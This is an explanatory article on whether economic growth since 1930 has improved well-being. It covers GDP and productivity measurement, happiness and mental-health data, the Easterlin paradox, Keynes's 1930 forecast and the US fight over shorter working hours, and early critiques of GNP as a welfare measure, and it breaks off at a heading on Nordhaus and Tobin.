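# Has economic growth made people better off? Output, working hours, happiness and mental health since 1930

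## What is being compared: output, working time and well-being

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services that a country produces. Since 1930, the output of the industrial countries has increased several times over. Early in that period, many economists and politicians expected growth to bring short working weeks and better lives, as well as more goods. To check that expectation, researchers compare output with working hours, people's ratings of their own lives, and mental illness. These are measured in different ways, and much of the disagreement about growth and happiness comes from differences in which measures researchers compare and over how many years.

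### Output, hours and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value that production inside a country adds in a year. A baker who buys $1 of flour and sells the loaf for $3 adds $2, because the flour is already counted in the miller's output. GDP in current prices can rise just because prices rise, so statisticians revalue each year's goods and services at the prices of a single reference year. The result is real GDP, and dividing it by the population gives real GDP per person.

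Comparisons between countries must also correct for differences in prices. Market exchange rates mislead because a haircut or a month's rent usually costs much less in a poor country than in a rich one. Statisticians instead use purchasing power parities, which are conversion rates based on what each currency buys at home. The draft standards in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters* (2024) reject exchange rates for comparing living standards for this reason. Even with these corrections, GDP does not measure welfare. It omits most unpaid work at home, and the United Nations' draft *Introduction* to the same standards notes that compilers of national accounts routinely advise against using GDP as a direct measure of well-being.

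Productivity, here, is output per hour worked. It connects GDP to working time through a simple identity:

real GDP per person = output per hour × hours per worker × share of the population in work

In an invented country of 1,000 people, 500 people each work 2,000 hours a year and produce $20 of goods an hour. GDP is $20 million, or $20,000 per person. If better machines raise output to $22 an hour, GDP per person rises to $22,000 with no extra work. It also rises to $22,000 if output stays at $20 an hour and either the 500 workers each work 2,200 hours or 50 more people take jobs working 2,000 hours. GDP per person is the same in all three cases, but only the better machines raise productivity, which is output per hour worked.

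Suppose that productivity doubles to $40 an hour. The country could keep its 2,000-hour working year and have $40,000 per person, halve the year to 1,000 hours and stay at $20,000, or settle on 1,500 hours and $30,000. Higher productivity lets people work less without losing income, but it does not by itself shorten their hours. Hours per worker can also fall while paid hours per inhabitant rise, for example when more women take paid jobs.

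Productivity depends on capital, technology and organisation as well as on how hard or how well people work, according to *GDP per hour worked* by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It can rise even when output falls. In 2020, during the pandemic, some countries lost a larger share of their working hours than of their output, so their measured productivity jumped.

Over longer periods the figure is more informative. According to the OECD, output per hour in the United States rose from $50.8 in 1995 to $84.1 in 2024, in constant dollars, a gain of about two thirds. In the same data, extra labour was the main source of GDP growth in 2024 in 18 of the 21 countries with suitable figures. Ireland has the highest output per hour, at $135.7, largely because multinational companies book profits and hold patents there. A national income figure that Irish statisticians adjust for such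 activity was 57% of GDP in 2024.

### Ratings of life and reports of mood

Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole. The standard question, in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). Official statisticians were slow to adopt such questions, but by 2023 close to 90% of OECD member countries collected data on life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

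For worldwide comparisons, researchers mostly use the Cantril ladder, a question in the polling company Gallup's World Poll. Respondents imagine a ladder numbered from 0 to 10, with "the best possible life for you" at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say which step they stand on. The poll typically surveys more than 100,000 people a year in some 140 countries, about 1,000 in most countries. The annual World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by their average ladder score, combines three years of answers to reduce sampling error.

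Older surveys have cruder scales. The US General Social Survey, which began in 1972, offers only three answers: very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Richard Easterlin, the economist who first studied such data, and his co-author O'Connor call all these questions measures of "happiness", because they give similar results about change over time and differences between groups. The exception is that, in comparisons at a single date, answers to the ladder question are more strongly related to income than answers about life satisfaction are. This may be because the image of a ladder, with a best and worst life at its ends, makes people think of their standing in the world.

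Emotional well-being is how often a person feels moods such as joy, stress or sadness. Someone can rate their life highly and still spend most days worried. Gallup asks people to answer yes or no to whether they felt enjoyment, worry and other emotions "during a lot of the day yesterday". The OECD recommends a 0-to-10 scale for yesterday's feelings. The European Social Survey covers the past week and offers four answers, from almost none of the time to almost all of it.

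These choices may affect the results. In Gallup data from 2005 to 2011, the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between national income and life ratings, but only 0.29 between national income and positive moods, and almost none for negative moods. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 none.) In *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling suspected that the yes-or-no format weakened the correlation with moods, because it cannot separate a slightly worried day from a dreadful one. Using the graded European questions in 33 countries, they found correlations with GDP per person of 0.85 for emotional well-being and 0.75 for life satisfaction. This suggests that the format matters, but European countries are also much more alike than countries worldwide, so the format is unlikely to be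 the only reason the results differ.

### Counting mental disorders

A mental disorder involves a pattern of symptoms that lasts and interferes with a person's life, so low mood alone is not a disorder. Epidemiologists measure how common a disorder is by its prevalence, the share of a population that has it at a given time or within a given period, often the past year. They estimate prevalence in four main ways.

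Symptom questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure mental health. Respondents report how often they have recently felt depressed, slept badly and the like, and researchers count those who score above a threshold. These questionnaires overlap with measures of mood. Fors Connolly and colleagues, for example, took their four emotional well-being items from the CES-D 8, a short depression questionnaire. Questionnaires also tend to overcount uncommon disorders. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 have depression, and that a questionnaire flags 40 of them but also 95 of the 950 who do not have it. Then 135 people score above the threshold, and treating their scores as diagnoses would put prevalence at 13.5% instead of 5%.

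In diagnostic interviews, an interviewer uses the criteria in a psychiatric manual to ask which symptoms a person has had, for how long, and how they affected daily life. This is closer to what a clinician does, but it is expensive, so few countries have repeated the same interview over several decades. The results also depend on people's memory and honesty.

Treatment records, such as prescriptions and hospital admissions, go back further and cover whole populations, but they leave out people who never sought help. Their trends also reflect the supply of care and attitudes towards it, as well as illness. Antidepressant use has risen sharply in many European countries over the past 20 years, yet the World Happiness Report finds no correlation between that rise and changes in life satisfaction. It lists less stigma, new treatments and revised clinical guidelines among the possible explanations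 for the increase.

Lastly, there are modelled estimates, the best known of which come from the Global Burden of Disease study. Many countries have no usable survey for most years, so researchers fill the gaps with a statistical model that uses data from neighbouring countries, other years and related variables. This gives every country a complete series, but where data are sparse, the trend depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If the model uses national income as a predictor, any link between income and illness in its estimates comes partly from the model itself.

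Changes in the age mix of a population can distort trends in the prevalence of a disorder, however prevalence is measured. If 6% of people under 50 and 3% of older people have a disorder, and the under-50s shrink from 70% to 50% of the population, overall prevalence falls from 5.1% to 4.5% even though the rate in each age group has stayed the same. Age-standardised prevalence avoids this by applying each year's age-specific rates to one fixed age mix.

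### Why researchers use the logarithm of income

Studies of income and happiness usually relate happiness to the logarithm of income, because of the shape of the data. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, plotted ladder scores against household income for 1.5 million Gallup respondents in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Scores climbed steeply at low incomes and then flattened. An extra $1,000 goes with a visible difference for a poor household and hardly any for a rich one. A logarithm behaves in the same way, since it rises by an equal amount each time income grows by an equal proportion. The usual equation is

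ladder score = a + b × ln(income)

where *ln* is the natural logarithm, *a* is a constant and *b*, the slope, is the number of ladder points that go with one extra log unit of income. For individuals Oparina and colleagues put the slope at about 0.4. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so doubling income adds 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.28, or about 0.3 points on the 0-to-10 scale. It makes no difference whether the move is from $5,000 to $10,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. A raise of $1,000, on the other hand, adds 0.04 points at an income of $10,000 and 0.004 at $100,000. To gain one whole point, a person would need about twelve times the income.

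The slope of 0.4 depends on who is compared with whom. It was 0.57 with no adjustments, 0.45 when comparing people in the same country and year, and 0.40 when those people were also alike in age, sex, education, employment, marital status and health. The last step is debatable. If money improves health, comparing only equally healthy people leaves out part of money's effect, but if illness lowers earnings, not adjusting for health overstates that effect. A slope of this kind also does not establish that income is the cause, although Oparina and colleagues note that studies of Chinese twins and Swedish lottery winners found effects close to the unadjusted slope of 0.57.

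The logarithm is an approximation. It fitted the raw averages well for the bottom three quarters of incomes, up to about $11,500 a year, but most people above that reported higher scores than the equation predicts.

If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, doubling income should add as much happiness in a rich country as in a poor one. The rich country needs many more dollars to double its income, but at equal percentage growth rates the two should gain happiness at the same pace. So if happiness in rich countries fails to rise over decades of growth, something other than the curve's flattening must explain it.

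### Three meanings of "output tracks well-being"

The claim that well-being rises with output can mean that richer countries are happier than poorer ones at a given date. Researchers call this comparison a cross-section, and hardly anyone disputes the result. In the Gallup data, ladder scores averaged 4.5 in low-income countries and 6.7 in high-income ones.

It can also mean that happiness moves with booms and recessions, and this too has good support. For example, Easterlin and O'Connor report that happiness in the United States fell to its lowest level on record during the recession of 2007 to 2009, then improved as the economy recovered.

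The dispute is over whether countries that grow faster over decades also see happiness rise faster. It concerns long-run trends, the direction of a series once booms and recessions average out. Easterlin argued that faster growth does not bring a faster rise in happiness, even though richer people and countries tend to be happier at any given time. Economists call this combination the Easterlin paradox. Here are three invented countries, observed 30 years apart, in which it holds.

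| | GDP per person, year 0 | GDP per person, year 30 | Growth per year | Life satisfaction, year 0 | Life satisfaction, year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $5,000 | $20,000 | 4.7% | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Country B | $20,000 | $40,000 | 2.3% | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Country C | $50,000 | $70,000 | 1.1% | 7.0 | 7.2 |

In both years, the richer countries are happier. Country A scores 4.7 when its output reaches $20,000, below the 6.0 that someone might have predicted from Country B's year-0 score. Country A gained 0.2 points while its output quadrupled, and Country C gained the same amount while its output grew by 40%. Recessions could still hurt in all three countries. If Country B's output fell by 5% in year 15, its satisfaction might well dip for a few years and then recover, leaving the last column unchanged.

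Happiness and output both rose in each of these countries. A researcher with data from Country A alone could easily conclude that growth had caused the rise in happiness. Easterlin and O'Connor emphasize that the paradox can hold even when happiness rises, as long as it does not rise faster where output grows faster. To test the paradox, they estimate a happiness trend and a growth rate for each country, then check whether the two are related across countries.

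Such a test needs long series. At 2% growth a year, income rises by about 22% in a decade, which at a slope of 0.4 implies a gain of 0.08 ladder points. A survey of 1,000 people in a rich country has a margin of error of about 0.12 points either way. So even if ten years of growth raised happiness by as much as the individual comparisons imply, two such surveys, one at each end of the decade, would be unlikely to detect it. A short series can also make a recovery look like a long-run trend if it starts in a slump and ends in a boom.

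## Before 1940: Falling working hours and the forecast of a 15-hour week

Working hours had long been falling when the forecasters of the 1930s made their predictions. *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) reports that Americans working full-time worked about 69 hours a week in 1830 and 47 in 1930.

The early figures come from two federal surveys, in 1880 and 1893, that asked manufacturers about their hours in past decades. Only firms that had survived could answer, and the economist William Sundstrom, in his essay on hours for *Historical Statistics of the United States*, warns that the samples are smaller and less reliable for earlier years. The surveys differ by up to four hours a week, but both show a clear fall. Across the whole economy, however, yearly hours may have risen. The economic historian Robert Whaples cites an estimate that they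 rose by about 10% over the nineteenth century, partly because people left farm work, which had slack seasons, for year-round jobs.

The fall was also uneven. The American factory week fell from about 60 hours in 1900 to 51 in 1919, with most of the drop around the First World War. It then hardly changed in the 1920s, the decade before the most famous forecast of shorter hours appeared in 1930.

### Why hours fell

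Workers had campaigned for shorter days since before the factory age. Philadelphia's carpenters struck for a ten-hour day in 1791 and lost. A wider labour movement took up the ten-hour day in the 1820s and the eight-hour day after the Civil War. The early laws achieved little. New Hampshire declared ten hours the legal working day in 1847 but let employers and workers agree on longer ones. Massachusetts passed the first enforceable limit in 1874, but it applied only to women. By 1930 most states limited hours in some way, yet Whaples reports that these laws covered only about 12% of employees.

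Some employers shortened the working week voluntarily. After Henry Ford introduced a five-day week in 1926, his company employed more than half of the roughly 400,000 Americans who had one. Many other employers doubted his motives and thought that cutting the week below about 48 hours brought no further gain in productivity.

Historians disagree about which of these forces mattered most. *Expansion of Leisure Time*, a survey by the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt, credits workers, who put pressure on employers, formed unions and changed jobs to get better hours. Most economic historians instead credit economic growth, which raised wages and so let people take more free time. When Whaples polled them, over 80% agreed that growth was the main reason hours fell before the Depression, and about two thirds rejected the idea that unions were the main reason.

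*Winning the Eight-Hour Day, 1909–1919* (Whaples, 1990) provides the most detailed evidence. It analysed changes in the working week across 274 cities and 118 industries. Whaples attributed about half of the fall in hours to the economic boom, a fifth to the wartime drop in immigration (many immigrants had been willing to work very long hours) and a seventh to stronger unions. Electrification and new laws also contributed.

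But higher pay cannot account for all of the boom's effect on working hours. Real wages rose by a little over 18% between 1914 and 1919. When Whaples compared cities, he found that those with 10% higher wages had working weeks only 0.5% to 1.3% shorter. At that rate, an 18% raise would shorten a 55-hour week by little more than an hour at most, but the factory week fell by more than four hours. The boom probably also made labour scarce, so workers could insist on shorter days. If so, it is hard to separate the effect of growth from that of workers' bargaining power.

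### Keynes's essay of 1930

John Maynard Keynes, the British economist, wrote "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" as a talk for student societies in 1928. According to Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), he revised it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, when the Great Depression had begun, and published the final version in 1931. He meant it as an answer to the pessimism of the time. He argued that part of the trouble was "technological unemployment", which arose because people were finding ways to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it, and he expected this to pass.

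His forecast rested on compound growth. Living standards had barely changed between 2000 BC and 1700, he argued, because there were few important inventions and little capital accumulated. Both had since taken off. Capital growing at 2% a year would increase about seven and a half times in a century, and he put the growth of technical efficiency at more than 1% a year. He therefore predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. The hundredth root gives the yearly growth rate:

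4^(1/100) ≈ 1.014, or 1.4% a year

8^(1/100) ≈ 1.021, or 2.1% a year

Living standards would double every 50 years at the lower rate and about every 33 years at the higher one. In 2015 Friedman found that US output per person was on track for the eightfold rise.

Friedman also considers Keynes's forecast for working hours roughly in line with the previous century, which seems generous. The American week had shortened by 22 hours since 1830. Another 22 hours would have brought it to 25 by 2030, and an equal percentage fall would have brought it to 32. A 15-hour week also required much faster productivity growth than the figures above suggest. A country that cuts its working week from 47 hours to 15, with the same share of people in work, needs about 25 times the output per hour (8 × 47/15) to produce eight times as much per person. That means growth of 3.3% a year for a century. Even the fourfold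 rise in output per person would need 2.6% a year.

Keynes thought people would choose free time because some of their wants had a limit. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them puts them above others. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. But he thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs and would then prefer to give their energies to "non-economic purposes". A warm house meets an absolute need, while a better house than the neighbours' meets a relative one, which growth cannot satisfy for everybody. If much of the spending in rich countries is on relative needs, people could keep working long hours however productive they become. Keynes offered no evidence on how spending divides between the two.

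Keynes wrote that humanity might solve its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within a century if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. He thought the pace would depend on control of population, avoidance of war and civil conflict, willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and the rate of saving, which he expected to take care of itself given the first three. Neither the condition on war nor the one on population held, but output in the rich countries still grew about as fast as he had predicted.

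The essay is less optimistic than its reputation suggests. Keynes believed that nature and habit had suited people to the struggle to make a living, and he thought with "dread" about how ordinary people would manage without it. He feared a general "nervous breakdown" of the kind he thought was already common among well-off wives who had lost their traditional tasks. He also thought that most people of his day with a private income and no duties had failed to make good use of their freedom, though he hoped that people would do better with experience.

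Keynes wrote that for ages to come everybody would need some work to be contented. He therefore wanted people to share out the remaining work as widely as possible, and thought that "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" might keep them satisfied for a long time. Later writers often misquote the 15-hour week as an estimate of how much work production would require. As The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* explains, his reasoning implies that production would need less. Keynes did not say how much less, but he suggested elsewhere in the essay that farming, mining and manufacturing might, within his own lifetime, need only a quarter of the usual effort. A quarter of a 48-hour week is 12 hours. *Expansion of Leisure Time* quotes him as saying that the world would one day produce everything it needs in two days, but that sentence is not in the essay.

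### The forecasts of technocrats and engineers

Keynes's forecast was cautious by the standards of the early 1930s. The Technocracy movement, which wanted engineers to run the economy, became famous in the United States in 1932 with much larger promises. The economist Stuart Chase collected the movement's estimates and similar ones in *The Economy of Abundance* (1934), which The Roots of Progress quotes at length.

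| Who | Working time | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| The technocrats | 16 hours a week | $20,000 a year per family (about $400,000 today) |
| Charles Steinmetz, electrical engineer | 2 hours a day | "Necessities and comforts" |
| Walter Polakov, engineer | 24 hours a week, with two weeks' holiday | No figure |
| Harold Rugg, educationist | 16 to 20 hours a week | A minimum living standard 10 to 20 times that of 1929 |
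| Buckminster Fuller, inventor | 364 hours a year, for 4 million workers | Basic necessities for all Americans |

Keynes projected a century of growth, but many of these writers thought the necessary machines already existed. Fred Henderson, another writer in Chase's collection, argued that the world could increase production tenfold without any new knowledge. Chase blamed waste, and believed that an "Industrial General Staff" under the president could double the standard of living.

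For this reason The Roots of Progress doubts that all the estimates were predictions. Some may have been claims about what industry could do, or complaints about how badly capitalism used it. That reading fits Fuller, whose figure covers bare survival, and Polakov, who wrote that his schedule "is enough" but did not say that anyone would settle for it.

Frances Perkins, who became Secretary of Labor in 1933, had little patience with such calculations. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), she said the technocrats believed "that you could do all this by mathematics". She thought the most serious attempt to legislate a short week grew out of this belief.

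### The 30-hour bill of 1933

American working hours fell sharply in the early 1930s because there was too little work. According to Sundstrom, the scheduled week in manufacturing fell only from 49.6 hours in 1929 to 47.9 in 1932, while the hours people actually worked fell from 48.3 to 34.8. By 1932 about half of American employers had cut hours, often to avoid laying off more people. The cereal maker Kellogg's and the tyre industry in Akron, Ohio, adopted a six-hour day. President Herbert Hoover's administration encouraged this work-sharing but left it voluntary.

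In December 1932 Senator Hugo Black of Alabama proposed to make a 30-hour week compulsory. His bill would have barred from interstate and foreign trade any goods from a workplace where people worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. The encyclopedia entry *Thirty-Hour Week* says that the American Federation of Labor (AFL), then the main union federation, drafted the bill and that Black hoped it would create 6 million jobs.

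The idea was to divide the same work among more people. Four people working 30 hours a week do as much as three working 40. But if all four earn the old weekly wage, the employer pays a third more for the same work, and if hourly pay stays the same, the original three each lose a quarter of their income. Black's first bill did not set wages.

The Senate passed the Black thirty-hour bill by 53 votes to 30 on 6 April 1933, a month after President Franklin Roosevelt took office. The bill then stayed in House committees for five years. Kidd reports in *Black Thirty-Hour Bill* that Roosevelt found the limit on hours too rigid. Perkins made the same objection, and recalled in the Columbia University Libraries interviews that she had told an audience nobody had yet invented a "six hour cow". Roosevelt was also uneasy about a ban on imports made by people who worked more than 30 hours a week.

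Perkins drew up a substitute that included minimum wages, but business disliked it too. In June, Congress instead passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which each industry adopted a code for wages, hours and competition. The codes did little to bring about a 30-hour week. About half of the employees they covered got a 40-hour week, and nearly 40% had a longer one.

Black tried again in 1935. In a minority report, *Thirty-Hour Work Week*, Senator Warren Austin (1935) set out the case against the new bill, drawing on testimony from economists and employers. The main argument was that cutting the week from 40 hours to 30 at the same weekly pay would raise hourly labour costs by a third, so prices would rise, sales would fall and firms would employ fewer people. Robert Wood, the president of the retailer Sears, Roebuck, opposed the bill on these grounds but thought his children might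 see a 30-hour week. That August the Senate voted 61 to 23 against substituting Black's bill for another measure, according to the roll-call database Voteview.

### Rival accounts of the bill's failure

Hunnicutt argues that business had come to see leisure as a threat to growth, and that the administration made other concessions to unions to avoid the 30-hour week proposed in the Black bill. The Recovery Act guaranteed unions the right to organise and bargain collectively, and in his view they accepted this in place of the shorter week. In *Work Without End*, he cites the New Deal official Leon Keyserling, who traced the Act to the "desire to get rid of the Black bill".

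Whaples notes that most historians explain the Recovery Act differently. In Kidd's account, Black's bill set off a wider contest. Business groups wanted relief from antitrust law, unions wanted legal protection, and Roosevelt's planners were considering public works and subsidies. The Act included something for each of them, and working hours were only one part of it.

Perkins's memories support Hunnicutt's narrower point that the administration set out to displace the bill, even if it also had other reasons for the Recovery Act. She told the Columbia University Libraries interviewer that the bill had "great standing in the Senate", and that she finally got Black to stop pressing for it by arguing that the codes would deal with long hours. Without the codes, she would have offered a wage-and-hour law as a substitute.

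Hunnicutt's larger claim is that the politics of these years and a new enthusiasm for consumption ended a century of falling hours. This is harder to establish. Whaples objects that *Work Without End* relies heavily on what intellectuals said about leisure, even though workers and employers decided working hours. Union support for the bill may also have been shallow. Perkins recalled in the Columbia University Libraries interviews that labour leaders had endorsed it without giving it any real thought. The bill's main purpose was to spread scarce jobs, so the case for it was bound to weaken once jobs returned.

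Kellogg's offers better evidence of what workers wanted, because employees there voted on their hours. In 1946, after the war, 87% of the women and 71% of the men chose to go back to the six-hour day. By 1957 most departments had switched to eight hours, and only about a quarter of the workforce, mostly women, still had the shorter shift. The last department gave up the six-hour day in 1985. In interviews with Hunnicutt, workers said they needed the money for consumer goods and to keep up with the neighbours. Several men added that too much time at home had led to quarrels. Management also had a reason to prefer long shifts, because health insurance costs the same per worker regardless of hours worked.

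Whaples warns that people tend to revise their memories to justify their choices, but the 1946 vote does not depend on memory. At this company, at least, most workers still wanted the short day well after the Depression ended, but lost interest over the following decade.

### The 40-hour week

The Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act in May 1935, which ended the codes on hours. In 1936 Congress imposed a 40-hour week on most government contractors, with extra pay for overtime. A year later Black sponsored a general bill with a 40-hour limit. Samuel (2000), in *Troubled passage*, blames much of the delay that followed on the unions. William Green, the AFL's president, wanted one standard for all workers and opposed a federal board to set hours by industry, which the leaders of the rival Congress of Industrial Organizations favoured. Some AFL officials also feared that any legal minimum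 wage would become a maximum.

Roosevelt signed the Fair Labor Standards Act on 25 June 1938. The Act set a limit of 44 hours a week, falling to 42 in October 1939 and 40 a year later, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Celebrating 75 Years of the Fair Labor Standards Act*. Employers could schedule longer weeks if they paid one and a half times the normal rate for the extra hours. The Act exempted agriculture and several other sectors, and the industries it covered employed only about a fifth of the labour force, according to Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*.

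The average factory week in 1940 was about 38 hours, already below the new limit, so the Act had little effect at first except in firms with unusually long hours. But it made 40 hours the legal standard, ten more than Black had wanted in 1933. The American working week rose during the Second World War and then settled close to that standard.

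## 1934 to 1972: How national output became a policy goal, and the first objections

When the Senate passed the 30-hour bill in 1933, nobody knew how far the American economy had shrunk. In 1932, the Senate had ordered the Department of Commerce to find out. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) traces the order to Senator Robert La Follette, who saw federal spending as a way out of the Depression and needed better information on where the money should go. The department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from a private research institute to run the study. The resulting report, *National Income, 1929-32* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1934), reached the Senate in January 1934.

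### What Kuznets measured

In *National Income, 1929-1932*, Kuznets (1934) added up the market value of the commodities and services that Americans produced in a year, then subtracted the value of the materials and equipment they used up. He called the result "national income produced". It fell 53%, from $83.0 billion in 1929 to $39.4 billion in 1932. The income that people received fell by less, 40%, because many businesses paid out more than they earned. Prices also fell. After roughly correcting for this, Kuznets estimated that income produced fell by 30% to 40% in real terms.

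Kuznets left out of his total several things that other researchers had included or might have. The largest was the unpaid work of housewives. He thought its value "must be imposing indeed", but he had no reliable way to estimate it and considered it part of family life rather than business life. *What's the Value of US Household Production?* (Conversable Economist, 2017) reprints a passage showing that he knew this omission would distort his results. During the Depression, families bought less and did more for themselves, so market income exaggerated the fall in national output.

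He also objected in advance to how people would use the figures. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* quotes his complaint that users read their own notions of welfare into the estimates. He wrote that a 30% fall in national income did not mean a 30% fall in welfare, and that a nation with twice the income of another was not twice "as well off", except under "a host of 'ifs'".

### From war planning to growth targets

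Kuznets wanted a measure of national output that was closer to welfare. In 1937 he wrote that it would be valuable to subtract "dis-service", including all spending on armaments. Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* quotes this passage from a history of GDP by the economist Diane Coyle, who thinks Kuznets was out of tune with his times.

During the Second World War, planners wanted to know how much the economy could produce and how much would remain for civilians after the army took its share. For that purpose, tanks and other military goods had to count as output. In 1942 the Department of Commerce began to publish gross national product (GNP), according to the College of Coastal Georgia's *How GDP came to be, part 2*. GNP is close to GDP, but it covers what a country's residents produce at home or abroad, whereas GDP covers what anyone produces inside the country's borders.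 "Gross" means that statisticians do not subtract the wear on machines and buildings.

The war years also show how far GNP can diverge from living standards. According to Nordhaus and Tobin's *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972), American GNP more than doubled in constant prices, from $169.5 billion in 1935 to $355.2 billion in 1945. Consumer spending rose by 46% over the same period. Defence and similar items accounted for $139.7 billion of the 1945 total.

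After the war, governments agreed on common rules for measuring national output. A committee under the British economist Richard Stone reported in 1947, and the first international System of National Accounts followed in 1953, with six standard accounts and twelve tables, according to the UN Statistics Division. Shared rules let governments compare growth between countries and set joint targets. In an early example, West European governments pledged to raise total production by 25% in five years, for the sake of security as well as living standards, according to a report of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe.

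OECD ministers set the best-known target at their first council, in Paris in November 1961. They aimed to raise the combined real GNP of the 20 member countries by 50% between 1960 and 1970, or about 4.1% a year. Hansard (1961), the record of the British parliament, prints their communiqué. The ministers wanted growth as a means to higher living standards, high employment, freer trade and more aid to poor countries. But they set a number only for growth, and they did not mention shorter working hours. The target was for total output. If population grew by 1% a year, a 50% rise in GNP would raise GNP per person by about 36%.

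The member countries beat the target. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe welcomed this in its *Reply to the memorandum from the Secretary General* (1970) and noted that the OECD had set a new target of 65% for the 1970s.

### What the measure leaves out

Suppose a father looks after his small daughter at home. He then takes an office job at $40,000 a year and hires a carer, who had no paid work before, for $25,000. If the office's output rises by what it pays him, GDP goes up by both wages, or $65,000. The country has gained $40,000 worth of office work, but the other $25,000 is for the same care the father used to give unpaid, which GDP did not count. The country has also lost whatever the carer used to do at home in those hours, and GDP does not record that loss.

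Such moves were common after the war, as more women took paid jobs. To estimate their effect, statisticians multiply the hours that people spend on housework, cooking, childcare and similar tasks by the market wage for domestic work. The government economist Benjamin Bridgman, as reported in Conversable Economist, estimated that household production was equal to 37% of US GDP in 1965 and 23% in 2014. Adding it to GDP would therefore lower growth over those 49 years by about 0.2 percentage points a year, in current dollars. GDP did overstate growth, but most of the growth in the period remains after this correction.

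GDP also leaves out leisure, so it misses the gain when people use higher productivity to work shorter hours. This is a particular problem when checking the forecasts of the 1930s, because a country that had cut its hours as Keynes expected would have a lower GDP than one that had kept its old hours.

Whether cleaning up pollution adds to GDP depends on who pays. Suppose a factory dumps waste in a river. GDP includes the factory's product but subtracts nothing for the dead fish. If the town then hires a firm to clean the river, that spending adds to GDP. If the factory has to treat the waste itself, the treatment is a business cost and adds nothing, even though the river may be just as clean.

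Some spending only repairs or prevents damage, such as cleaning the river, rebuilding after a flood, hospital treatment after a car crash, and burglar alarms. All of this spending adds to GDP, but GDP does not subtract the harm done by the flood, the crash or the burglaries.

GDP per person is an average, so it is the same whether the gains from growth go to everyone or to a few. Since extra money goes with a larger gain in life satisfaction for the poor than for the rich, two countries with equal growth could see quite different changes in well-being.

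### Abramovitz, Mishan and Kennedy

A few critics raised objections of this kind in the 1950s, and such objections were widespread by the end of the 1960s. According to Moss (1973), in *Introduction to "The Measurement of Economic and Social Performance"*, critics were attacking GNP "both as a goal of national effort and as a measuring rod" when economists began planning a conference on measurement in late 1969.

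Moses Abramovitz, an American economist who studied long-run growth, had raised the most basic doubt ten years earlier in *The welfare interpretation of secular trends in national income and product* (1959). He was sceptical that long-run changes in the growth of output were even a rough guide to changes in the growth of welfare. Economists had usually assumed that economic welfare, the part that money can measure, moves in the same direction as welfare as a whole.

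The usual reply was that GNP measures production and that no serious economist takes it for welfare. GNP is indeed defined as a measure of production, but economists regularly cite output per person as evidence about living standards. Nordhaus and Tobin, two Yale economists, agreed that maximising GNP was not a proper aim of policy, but thought their colleagues' everyday use of it gave the impression that economists worshipped it. They also conceded that they could not say whether a society with cars and television was happier than that of their great-grandparents, or how far people's gains from consuming more were offset by displeasure that others were consuming more too. Economists still had no answer in 1972 to the point Abramovitz had raised, because they had no data on happiness that they were willing to use.

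E. J. Mishan, a British economist, went further in *The Costs of Economic Growth* (1967). According to a summary by Policy Research in Macroeconomics, he argued that output could expand while people's welfare declined. His main concern was what economists call external costs, such as noise, fumes and traffic, which fall on people who have no part in the transactions that cause them. If these costs grow faster than the benefits of the extra goods, growth makes people worse off.

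Nordhaus and Tobin accepted that such costs were real and that the national accounts missed them, but they blamed faulty prices rather than growth. Drivers and electricity companies could pollute the air without charge, so there was too much driving and too much dirty electricity, and this would be equally true in an economy that did not grow. They wanted to make polluters pay, and called stopping growth "a blunt instrument for cleaner air, prodigiously expensive and probably ineffectual". This is a good answer to the proposal to stop growth but a weaker one to Mishan's claim about welfare, because until governments charge for pollution, some of the measured growth is not a gain. Nordhaus and Tobin also set aside global dangers, such as pollution melting the polar ice caps, as a matter on which economists had little to say.

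Senator Robert Kennedy made the most famous attack on GNP on 18 March 1968, just after he entered the race for president. He told students in Kansas that GNP included cigarette advertising, ambulances for road accidents, locks for doors and jails for the people who break them, but not the health of children or the joy of their play. "It measures everything, in short, except that which makes life worthwhile," he said. Forty years later, a senator who had worked on Kennedy's campaign read part of the speech aloud at a U.S. Senate hearing on GDP.

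Economists disagreed about whether measures of welfare should include protective spending, such as spending on locks and jails. Suppose that burglaries increase and a household spends $200 on locks instead of restaurant meals. GNP is unchanged, but the household is only about as safe as before and eats out less. Many economists since Kuznets have therefore wanted to exclude protective spending. Stanley Lebergott, an economic historian at Wesleyan University, saw no basis for excluding any part of GNP, including defence, police and public health, according to Wesleyan Magazine's *A Sparkling Work of Scholarship* (2015).

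People buy locks because, given the burglars, they are better off with them than without them. Nordhaus and Tobin acknowledged this possibility, but argued that a measure of welfare should still reflect that the world had become more dangerous. That seems right for new dangers. But heating also protects against cold, and food against hunger, and Nordhaus and Tobin granted that it was very hard to draw a line between spending like this and spending on locks.

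Rearranging the spending figures would not account for children's health or play, however, and Nordhaus and Tobin agreed that societies also needed other measures.

### Nordhaus and Tobin's Measure of Economic Welfare

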